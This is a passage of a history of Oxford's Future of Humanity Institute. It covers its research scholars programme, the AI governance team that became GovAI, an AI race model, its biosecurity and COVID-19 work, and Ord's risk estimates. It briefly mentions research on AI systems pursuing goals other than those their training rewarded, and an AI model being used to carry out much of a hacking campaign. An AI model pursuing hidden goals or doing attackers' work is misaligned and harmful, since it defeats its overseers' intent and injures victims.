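Their main complaint was about the same freedom. One scholar, trained in mathematics, had expected to cope well after writing a master's thesis with barely any supervision. But a supervisor had suggested the theorem for that thesis, and the scholar could tell whether a proof was right. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often didn't know whether a paper was good or the work was going too slowly. Other scholars also found that they had to create their own structure, though one complained of too many talks and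 seminars.

A philosopher in the group and a colleague with a different specialism both wanted more senior people to guide them in their own fields. This was a predictable drawback of bringing together people from many fields and encouraging them to explore widely. Someone else missed working towards a common goal in a close team.

Another scholar gave fewer talks and went to fewer conferences than in a previous job, because the programme offered little incentive to deal with anyone outside FHI. Cotton-Barratt also worried about this kind of isolation. He thought effective altruism would be much worse if it cut itself off from other intellectual work, and he wanted a good share of its people to spend part of their careers elsewhere.

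Hadshar published these comments while the third round was open, to help potential applicants, and warned that they were probably not representative. The eight or so scholars who did not reply may have been happier or less happy than the rest. Still, the comments are frank for recruitment material, and the summer fellows reported similar trouble. Fifteen of the 27 had some difficulty with their mental health that summer, and four said the fellowship had contributed. Two of those four blamed its open-ended tasks and unclear idea of success. The pandemic and the remote format probably made the difficulties worse. Thirteen fellows said the programme had helped them with their difficulties.

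FHI's list of highlights from the scholars' work includes a paper in *Science* examining which restrictions slowed COVID-19 in 41 countries, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which examined how a trained AI system might come to pursue a goal different from the one its training rewarded. Ough also credits two scholars with helping Owain Evans create his test of AI truthfulness. These projects were collaborations, often with people outside the programme, so although scholars contributed to important research, it is unclear from these examples how much of it depended on them. FHI's list also includes a prize-winning paper on early warning signs in AI co-written by Carla Zoe Cremer, who later criticised FHI's approach to existential risk.

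### Where the scholars went

Ten scholars left in autumn 2020. The first cohort had only nine members, so at least one of the ten was probably from the second cohort and left early, which FHI allowed. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* named eight of the ten and gave their plans.

| First destination | Scholars |
|---|---|
| Another post at FHI | 3 |
| University study or research outside FHI | 3 |
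| A think tank | 1 |
| A new organisation | 1 |
| An AI laboratory | 0 |
| Government | 0 |
| Not made public | 2 |

The table counts each person once, by main occupation. Ashwin Acharya, for example, worked at a think tank on emerging technology while studying part-time for a master's degree, and counts under think tanks. Ondrej Bajgar counts under universities because he had an offer of a doctoral place at Oxford, although he also became an FHI affiliate.

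As a scholar, Cassidy Nelson wrote about engineered pathogens and contributed to a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry on biological threats. By the time she left the programme, she was acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team and was finishing a doctorate in mathematical ecology. The following year she co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Carina Prunkl, another scholar, worked on AI policy and helped write a guide for machine learning researchers who had to describe the wider effects of their work. She then took a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Ozzie Gooen left the programme with a grant of $200,000 to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.

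The list is too small and too early to show much about the programme's lasting effect. It covers first steps in 2020, not where these people work in 2026, and it leaves out the rest of the second cohort, anyone who came later, the doctoral scholars and the summer fellows. It includes no confirmed AI laboratories, but the two private destinations could be laboratories, and others may have moved to one later. Ough counts dozens of former FHI people in laboratories, think tanks and government, but does not separate the scholars from everyone else.

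FHI was also the largest single destination, with three scholars taking jobs there. This suggests that the programme met its original purpose of supplying the institute with broader researchers, but those jobs depended on FHI, which would soon be unable to hire.

### Whether the programme made the difference

A selective programme can have impressive alumni simply because it chose impressive applicants. FHI looked for people who were already curious, self-directed and concerned about the long term, and rejected more than nine in ten applicants. Many of those it accepted would probably have done well without the programme.

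Cotton-Barratt knew this, so he and his colleagues asked scholars what they would otherwise have done, judged the usefulness of their work and planned to check on their careers a few years later. They also compared the scholars with people who had narrowly failed to join. That comparison is the most informative method, because the two groups should have been similar at the start.

But the groups were very small. Suppose that five years later seven of ten scholars were working on risks to humanity's future, compared with five of ten people who had just missed a place. If the programme had no effect and everyone had a 60 per cent chance of doing such work, the scholars would still lead by at least two about one time in four. With 27 people in each group, the total FHI planned to take over three rounds, a lead of at least five, such as 19 to 14, would still occur about one time in ten. The groups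 might also have differed from the start. Someone who turned down a place may have had a better offer, and someone the panel rejected may have seemed less promising. FHI could have avoided such systematic differences by drawing lots among the last few candidates for the final places, but it would still have needed many more people.

Cotton-Barratt had no plans to publish the results, because with so few scholars it would be hard to protect their privacy. He had also started the programme without a precise, written account of how it would do good. He was fairly sure that something like it would be valuable and wanted to find out where the value lay. This was a reasonable way to begin an experiment, but it left outsiders with no clear standard for judging it. He was aiming mainly at benefits around 40 years away, and secondarily at those about 15 years away.

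He said that if the programme failed, scholars might do fairly good things, but on average less than they would have done elsewhere. This could happen because ordinary academic pressure turned out to be useful motivation, or because the community became too inward-looking. The complaints about structure and isolation make both plausible. One scholar thought the programme had helped much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with a career or with doing good.

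The summer fellowship provides better evidence of a direct effect, at least in a few cases. One fellow got a paid research job with their mentor, and another received two grants to continue the summer's project and do related work. Selection alone does not easily explain these outcomes, because they grew out of the fellowship itself. The median fellow could name five more experienced people to ask for advice before the summer and six more afterwards.

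On average, the fellows rated the summer 8.6 out of 10 compared with what they would otherwise have been doing, and only one gave it as little as 5. The organisers admitted that they had not made it easy to give negative feedback, so these scores are probably too high. They judged the fellowship clearly worthwhile but not clearly an outstanding success. The research scholars had far longer to make contacts and change direction, so the programme probably altered some careers too, but nobody has shown how many.

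### The freeze and the schemes that followed

The third round closed in September 2020, and FHI planned to interview in early October. Open Philanthropy had awarded £1.3 million that May for hiring new scholars, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* (2020). Late in the year, the hiring freeze stopped FHI from taking on research scholars. FHI does not seem to have published how many of the eight planned places it filled.

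FHI still expected to open applications in 2021, according to the programme's website, and gave the pandemic as one reason the timetable was uncertain. Open Philanthropy also continued to support FHI's early-career schemes that year. But because scholars stayed for only two years, the programme would shrink quickly without new ones. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, with a letter criticising Bostrom's management. Sandberg counts the departure of the junior researchers among the worst effects of the freeze.

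Other schemes did some of the same work. In February 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.8 million over two years to support people early in their careers, who could use the money for work or study (*Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future — Scholarship Support*, 2021). The grants offered much of the freedom of FHI's programme and needed no university appointment panel, but they did not provide an office full of colleagues, which many of FHI's scholars had valued as much as the money.

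MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began in California in late 2021, dealt with the complaint about structure. It places participants with experienced researchers for a few months, usually to work on problems close to the mentor's own. This makes it easier for beginners to tell whether they are making progress, but it gives them less say in what to work on, which FHI wanted its scholars to decide for themselves.

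The Oxford schemes closest to FHI's doctoral scholarships have been narrower. The Global Priorities Institute, FHI's neighbour, reserved its Parfit Scholarship for doctoral students in philosophy, and its *The Parfit Scholarship* page records no awards after 2023. The Institute for Ethics in AI, which Prunkl joined, is still recruiting. Its *DPhil Scholarships* offered up to two places for 2026–27 to students from any discipline, provided that their department nominated them and their research took a humanities-based approach.

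## The AI governance team and its departure from Oxford

FHI's largest team worked on AI governance. Sandberg writes that the institute's staff came to think technical solutions to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and use AI safely was a separate problem. For example, if building a system safely took an extra year, a company that feared losing to a rival might not wait.

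### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this worry mathematically four years before FHI had a governance team. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

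Building a successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each losing team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.4, team B has 1.1, both know these figures, and enmity is 1. If both took every precaution, A would win by 0.4 to 0.1. But B can overtake A by cutting its safety below 0.7, so A cuts its own safety in response, and so on. The race stops when A's safety falls to 0.3, which gives A a score of 1.1. B could match that score only by dropping every precaution, and its AI would then be certain to cause a disaster. A therefore wins, and its AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

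At an enmity of 0.5, A can stop at a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. Letting A win gives B an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. B could win by cutting its safety below 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be less than 0.3, so it has no reason to cut further.

The table gives the chance of disaster in the average race, calculated from the paper's formulas with capabilities drawn at random and µ set at 2.

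| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make these races more dangerous and, surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to weigh the slightly better chance of winning it gets by reducing safety against the possibility that it would have won anyway with a safer AI. Its best choice is a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams therefore choose complete safety and five choose 0.4. But a team that learns it is weak has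 a reason to take more risk, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to reduce safety.

However, extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

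Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also noted that secrecy, which makes teams safer in the model, could make agreements harder to reach in practice.

The model leaves out governments and customers, allows only one winner, and assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. Real companies disagree about the danger, and one that underestimates it will cut safety further than it would in the model. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the incentive behind them is plausible. Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row of the table was close to reality in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now release new AI models every few months and compare them on public tests, so their situation is closer to the last row.

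### Dafoe's programme

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lists a 2016 paper he wrote with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn on what good policy for superintelligent machines would require. In 2017 he joined FHI to set up the Governance of AI Program, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018.

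Dafoe set out the team's questions in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). One part covered technical questions, such as how fast AI might improve and how hard it would be to make safe. Another covered politics, including public opinion, the power of large companies and relations between rival states. The last was about what ideal governance would look like if countries could agree on it. Dafoe was concerned with extreme dangers other than machines with the wrong goals, such as a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow or a war between great powers.

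A reader discussing GovAI quoted a passage containing three of these questions: when the state should become involved, what legal and other tools it could use to control AI companies, and how likely governments were to treat AI research as a national security matter by the time the technology became transformative. The last question became practical in 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds.

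GovAI credits the agenda with helping to define the field, and Sandberg writes that it gave AI governance "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". Both have an interest in thinking so, but few other groups were studying the long-term politics of AI at the time.

The team used methods from political science, history and law. It surveyed the American public and 524 machine learning researchers about how society should govern AI. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. They found that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that the support may be cynical and easily lost.

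### Misuse, China and the windfall clause

In 2017 FHI held a workshop on how people might misuse AI. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage of FHI, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and 24 others from universities, charities and companies. They looked about five years ahead and expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible.

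One of Brundage and colleagues' main examples was phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or money. A criminal could send the same crude message to millions of people, or spend hours researching one victim and writing something convincing. The researchers expected AI to remove this trade-off by writing a convincing message for every victim. They also predicted fake video and audio of politicians, automated propaganda, and software that would find weaknesses in other software.

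The report received wide press coverage. Its most disputed idea was that researchers should sometimes delay or restrict publication of work that others could misuse. OpenAI, where some of the co-authors worked, tried this in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model.

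Most of the digital and political predictions have since come true, some later than expected. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Around the same time, an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the year brought increasingly notable examples of AI in both cyberattack and cyberdefence.

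The predictions about physical attacks have held up less well. In one of the report's scenarios, an assassin hides a bomb in an office cleaning robot, which uses face recognition to find a government minister. No such attack is publicly known. Armies have used drones with some automatic targeting in Ukraine, but in 2026 GovAI was still studying when and how general-purpose AI could let drones operate on their own in contested areas.

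Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in 2018. The Chinese government had announced the year before that it wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and many Americans feared that China was already catching up. Ding compared the two countries' chips, data, research and commercial AI industries, and scored China's overall potential at about half that of the United States, with China ahead only in data. He also argued that China's AI policy was less centralised than outsiders assumed, since companies and local governments had their own aims, and that Chinese experts were debating the ethics of AI too.

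Sandberg credits the study with correcting several popular misconceptions, and Ding gave evidence to a commission of the US Congress in 2019. The study mainly assessed the present, so it contains few forecasts to check. Ding was right that China's greatest weakness was in chips, which the United States later exploited with export restrictions. But by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than his scores might suggest. It is too early to tell whether China will meet its target for 2030.

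The windfall clause was a proposal for sharing the wealth from AI. In a 2020 report, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies should promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Under one illustrative schedule, a company would give:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's economic output;
- 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output;
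- 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent;
- half of anything above that.

If world output were $100 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion would give away $209 billion, or about a tenth of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that companies might agree because the promise would cost them little at the time. Huge profits were unlikely for any one company, while goodwill from governments, employees and the public would be useful immediately. They also argued that American company law would probably allow directors to make such a promise. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a company that rich might resist the courts or move its profits to another company that had not signed.

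No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in 2019, capping its investors' returns and assigning any excess to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The clause was more a precaution than a forecast, and it remains untested because no company has earned close to 1 per cent of world output. GovAI's researchers still work on the subject, and in 2025 published a study of how countries might share the benefits of AI.

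### Why the team left

GovAI became an independent non-profit in 2021. Sandberg writes that it did so to escape bureaucratic restrictions from the administration of the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen most of FHI's hiring and fundraising the year before. But GovAI said at the time that it left because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior post, which the university said he could not hold alongside his Oxford appointment. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on that appointment.

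GovAI added in its announcement that the team had already considered becoming a non-profit, because overheads would be much lower and it could do more kinds of work. Most of its members were also at other universities, companies and think tanks by then.

The two explanations are compatible. Dafoe's job offer explains the timing, and the restrictions help explain why the team preferred leaving to finding a new Oxford director. GovAI's account is more specific and dates from the time. But several of the people involved still worked for FHI and needed the university's approval to join the new organisation, so they had good reason not to criticise the university publicly.

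GovAI separated gradually. It stayed in Trajan House, the same building as FHI, and its new acting director, Garfinkel, remained an FHI research fellow and head of the institute's own AI governance team. Dafoe became president, an advisory role. The Centre for Effective Altruism acted as fiscal sponsor, holding GovAI's money and providing its legal status. GovAI describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation, so it apparently relied on a sponsor until some time in 2024.

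### What independence changed

Garfinkel reported at the end of 2021 that leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design. The team had raised $3.8 million during the move, while FHI was still under its fundraising freeze. Although GovAI was now free of the faculty, it had much the same funders as before and was almost as dependent on one foundation. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

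GovAI could also set its own salaries instead of following Oxford's scales. It has not published a comparison, so it is unclear how much pay rose or whether the increase made recruitment easier.

In return, the team gave up the university's name and its place in an academic department, where it could more easily have supervised doctoral students. It also lost some of the distance from industry that a university provides. When GovAI announced that Dafoe would help to lead it while working at DeepMind, a reader pointed out that Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, had a financial interest in AI regulation, one of GovAI's main subjects. GovAI replied that people would stay out of decisions where they had a clear conflict of interest, and that it was aiming for a board without a majority from industry, government or academia. It did not accept money from private companies at that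 time. These rules partly addressed the concern, but GovAI had to write and enforce them itself.

FHI lost its largest team, and could not easily replace it because of the hiring freeze.

GovAI has since grown to the size of FHI at its peak. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 a year earlier, and expected six more in January 2026. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly double the previous year's total and roughly twice what FHI's record 2018 grant offered per year. About 60 per cent of the spending went on staff, including fellows. In April 2025 GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, and it planned to open another in Washington in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was still one of its main funders.

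Much of this growth has been in training. GovAI's three-month fellowships received about 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 people, or fewer than one in 200. GovAI reports that about 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, though many might have found such jobs without the fellowship, given how strict the selection is. It also employs research scholars, as FHI did, but for one year instead of two.

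GovAI's research has become more practical since 2018. Its staff now advise AI companies on safety policies, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models. One 2025 report compared the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found little difference.

A study by Luca Righetti shows how the team now approaches extreme risks. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but these tests do not measure how likely an attack is. Righetti estimated this using past cases and expert forecasts. In his scenario, AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that one person acting alone would start an epidemic might then rise from 0.15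 to 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Eleven outside reviewers made similar central estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

The people who built the team now work in government, industry and universities as well as at GovAI. The posts in the table date from 2025 or early 2026, except for Dafoe's.

| Person | Part in the team | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder | Joined DeepMind in 2021 and led a team on long-term strategy and governance |
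| Ben Garfinkel | Founding member of the Yale group | Executive director of GovAI |
| Jade Leung | Member at the 2017 launch | AI adviser to the British prime minister, and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Markus Anderljung | Head of policy when GovAI became independent | Director of policy and research at GovAI |
| Jeffrey Ding | Wrote the study of China | Assistant professor at George Washington University, and member of GovAI's board |
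| Robert Trager | Led strategic modelling when GovAI became independent | Co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Oxford did not abandon AI governance, and some of FHI's work on AI continues there outside the faculty. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) records Trager's post at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Toby Ord also works. The initiative is named after the Martin School, FHI's first patron.

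### Smaller offshoots

FHI's role in the organisations often credited to it varied a great deal. Of those below, only GovAI clearly spent much of its early life inside the institute before becoming independent, though it had its roots at Yale.

| Organisation | FHI's connection |
|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Part of FHI until 2021 |
| Global Priorities Project | Run jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism |
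| Lighthill Risk Network | Set up by an FHI research associate, together with an FHI programme |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | An FHI administrator helped to start it |
| AI Impacts | Shared researchers and a major survey |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Grew out of research led by Dafoe |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | Run by a former FHI research scholar |
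| AI Objectives Institute | Its founder had written papers with FHI staff |

The Global Priorities Project studied how governments should set priorities and deal with unprecedented risks from technology. In 2015 it published a paper with FHI on how to divide risk-reduction efforts between the present and the future. It was a joint project, not a spin-off, and is easy to confuse with the Global Priorities Institute, a separate research centre at Oxford.

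AI Impacts is a more doubtful case, because FHI helped to produce its best-known work but did not found it. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in California in 2014, two years before Grace ran the survey of AI researchers with Owain Evans. Ough, however, writes that Grace began the project with Evans and others, and counts it among FHI's achievements.

FHI had a stronger intellectual influence on the Cooperative AI Foundation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, argued that researchers should study how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. The paper led to the foundation, which had $15 million to spend on the subject.

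FHI's link with the AI Objectives Institute is the weakest. Peter Eckersley started the institute shortly before he died in 2022. He was a computer scientist who had worked for many years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. He had written a paper with Sandberg on the dangers of brain emulation and had co-written *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. FHI may have influenced his thinking, but there is no good evidence that it founded or housed his institute.

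## The pandemic, The Precipice and advice to governments

While the AI governance team was growing, a smaller team at FHI worked on biosecurity, the prevention of outbreaks that people cause by accident or on purpose. Its members included Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, both trained as doctors, and Piers Millett, who had worked for the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or producing biological weapons.

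### The biosecurity team

The team worried most that cheaper, easier-to-use biotechnology would let more people create dangerous pathogens. In 2020 Sandberg and Nelson modelled whether the greater threat came from a few powerful attackers or many weak ones. The answer depends on how many difficult steps an attack requires. Suppose a state laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, an amateur has a 10 per cent chance, and 10,000 amateurs try for every laboratory. With five steps, the laboratory has a 59 per cent chance of success, while the amateurs together can expect 0.1 successes. If technology cuts the process to two steps, the laboratory's chance rises to 81 per cent, but the amateurs can expect 100 successes. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the team wanted to keep at least some steps hard.

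One way to do that is to be careful with information. In 2019, Lewis, Millett, Sandberg and two colleagues applied Bostrom's idea of an information hazard to biology. They argued that scientists should consider the danger before starting an experiment, because it may be too late to contain a result once they have it. Scientists should also ask whether publication would help defenders more than attackers, and choose a form of publication that favours defenders. Secrecy meant to hinder attackers can also hinder people testing antidotes. In one of the paper's cases, the discoverers of an apparently new botulinum toxin withheld its gene sequence in 2013 because no antidote seemed to exist, but other scientists later found that an existing antitoxin worked.

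In *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020), Lewis, Jordan and colleagues considered how investigators might trace an engineered organism to its source. Genetic engineers can often get the same result in several ways, and their training, habits and equipment influence which one they choose, so their choices together form a kind of signature. Other researchers had trained a machine learning program on DNA that laboratories in 37 countries had deposited in a public collection. The program identified the right laboratory, out of more than 1,000, about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for an earlier program.

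Better tracing could make careless laboratories more careful and deter attackers who want to stay hidden. It could also stop a country from retaliating against the wrong enemy. Lewis and colleagues added that rival states would find this research less threatening than most biodefence, since it has little use in an attack. But the program was trained on the work of scientists who published openly and did not disguise what they had done, whereas an attacker might imitate another laboratory's style. The method also assumes that somebody engineered the organism, so it could wrongly attribute a natural virus to a laboratory. Three in ten of its answers were wrong, so it could help investigators decide where to look but could not prove guilt.

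Lewis also helped David Manheim compile a list of 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people to dangerous pathogens. Sandberg thinks the list helped inform the debate about whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, though a record of earlier accidents cannot show where a particular virus came from.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie represented FHI at the Biological Weapons Convention's meeting in Geneva in December 2017. Outside groups can speak at these meetings, but only states make decisions. FHI was one of many groups seeking the delegates' attention, and a coordinator delivered that year's *Joint NGO Statement to the Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2017) on behalf of 19 organisations and 40 individuals. Nothing suggests that FHI changed what the states decided. The convention still has no inspectors, and Toby Ord later noted that its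 annual budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

### The outbreak and the forecasting project

According to Sandberg, the biosecurity team noticed the new coronavirus early in 2020 and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. Ough writes that the team was drawing attention to the epidemic in Wuhan shortly before the first lockdowns. Neither gives a date, so the warning may have come before or after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. FHI still held a launch event for Ord's new book on 6 March, about two weeks before Britain locked down. The advice was good, but it was a private warning to colleagues, so it is weak evidence of whether FHI could have alerted a government.

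FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting project, led by Jan Kulveit. It combined mathematical models of the epidemic with estimates from unusually good forecasters, and published the results on a public website. By FHI's account, the site reached 10,000 users a day, and the team prepared analyses for officials in several governments. Tim Telleen-Lawton, a private donor, and BERI, a Californian charity that supports university research groups, funded the project, according to *FHI paper published in Science*, an announcement of the project's main paper.

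By June 2020 the team wanted to forecast the second wave about three months ahead. It had estimates of how well restrictions worked and how the seasons affected the virus, and forecasters who could predict when governments would act. In *How we failed*, Kulveit and Leech (2022) think that between $100,000 and $500,000 would have made the project much more useful. A large funder from outside effective altruism offered $100,000, but Oxford could not accept it in a way that would let the team hire the forecasters in time. Ough adds that some of the money was for outside software engineers, which also made the grant hard for the university to handle.

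The team tried to take the money through a charity instead. The funder could give only to charities it had vetted, and vetting would have taken too long and cost too much for a grant of that size. Effective altruist funders then declined to step in. Kulveit and Leech therefore blame the university, the original funder and the effective altruist funders. The failure came several months before the faculty froze FHI's hiring, so Oxford's ordinary procedures were enough to cause it.

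Kulveit and Leech, who both worked on the project, believe the result would probably have been the best forecast of its kind for Western countries, but nobody can test that. *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Muehlhauser, 2020) explains that FHI's largest funder had already hired Good Judgment, a forecasting company, in March to publish pandemic predictions from forecasters who had ranked among the most accurate 1 or 2 per cent. Good Judgment did not offer the same combination of forecasters and epidemic models, so the second project was not necessarily redundant.

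The Czech Republic is the most likely place where the group changed a decision. Kulveit and others created an advisory body there that could use their analyses without waiting months for journal review. Kulveit was fairly confident that this kind of work had improved at least one country's policy during at least one wave. That is a participant's judgement, and others who admired the project doubted that it had made a major difference, such as preventing 10,000 deaths.

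### Which restrictions slowed the virus

The forecasting project also led to FHI's best-known research on the pandemic. In spring 2020 most governments introduced many restrictions within a few weeks, so it was hard to tell which ones had worked. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues tried to separate the restrictions' effects by comparing 41 countries, 34 of them in Europe, between 22 January and 30 May. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (2020) had 19 authors from many universities, but the lead authors and the senior author were FHI staff or affiliates. *Science* published the paper online in December 2020 and in print in February 2021.

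Two researchers independently looked up when each country introduced each measure, then resolved any differences. The model used reported cases and deaths to estimate the number of new infections each day. From these infections it estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. The model then estimated the set of effects that best explained how the number changed as countries added restrictions.

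| Measure | Estimated fall in the reproduction number | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed, such as bars and gyms | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
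| Stay-at-home order, on top of the other measures | 13% | −5 to 31% |

The intervals are wide partly because they allow for a measure working better in some countries than in others. The model multiplies the effects of the measures. Without restrictions, the average reproduction number was 3.3. Closing schools and universities multiplies that by 0.62, closing high-risk businesses by 0.82, and limiting gatherings to ten people by 0.58. Together, these measures reduce it to about 0.97, just low enough for the epidemic to shrink. Some countries might therefore have controlled the first wave without ordering everyone to stay at home.

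Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis under 206 sets of conditions, for example by leaving out a country or changing the assumed delay between infection and death. The effect of the stay-at-home order was less than 17.5 per cent in 96 per cent of these tests, and the effect of closing schools and universities was more than 35 per cent, also in 96 per cent of tests.

But the tests could not rule out every other explanation. People may have become more careful on their own, and closing schools may have worked partly by showing them how serious the situation was. Most countries closed their universities at almost the same time as their schools, so the study could not determine which closure mattered more.

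Many of the same researchers studied the second wave in 114 regions of seven European countries. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, found that closing schools and universities now reduced the reproduction number by only 7 per cent, with an interval of 4 to 10 per cent. They thought the most likely reason was that schools had introduced testing, ventilation and smaller groups, so closing them prevented fewer infections. A government that still relied on the first-wave figure of 38 per cent would have greatly overestimated the effect of closing its schools.

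The later study also had better evidence, because regions introduced fewer measures at around the same time. In the first wave, a region typically introduced 83 per cent of its other measures within the same ten days as any given one, compared with 23 per cent in the second. Banholzer, Lison and colleagues (2022) reviewed the wider literature in *The methodologies to assess the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19* and found fairly large variation between studies. The exact percentages in the 2020 paper are therefore less reliable than its broader finding that stay-at-home orders added relatively little once other strict measures were in place.

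The paper also lacked a cost-benefit analysis, which was what governments most needed. For an early version, the researchers asked people how much they would dislike each restriction, such as two weeks without bars or two months of compulsory masks, to weigh that dislike against the benefits. Kulveit and Leech write that they removed this part because reviewers found too much in it to attack. *Inferring NPI effectiveness*, a summary of the paper on a co-author's website, says more bluntly that the analysis was not good enough.

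Sandberg calls the paper one of the ten "most widely referenced" in the history of *Science*. This is wrong if he means citations by other researchers. Scinapse, a search index for academic papers, lists 763 citations, while the journal's most cited papers have tens of thousands. He may have meant online attention. In April 2024 Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research in the news and on social media, ranked the paper 12th of the 83,338 items from *Science* in its records. The ranking favours recent work, because few people shared papers online for most of the journal's history.

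### The Precipice

Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, is a book about existential risk for general readers. Ord argues that humanity entered an unusually dangerous period in 1945, when the first nuclear test showed that it might soon be able to destroy itself. In his view, humanity's power has since grown faster than its wisdom. If it can get through this period and make civilisation secure, it could take its time deciding what kind of future it wants.

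The book's best-known page is a table of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks above** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
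| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
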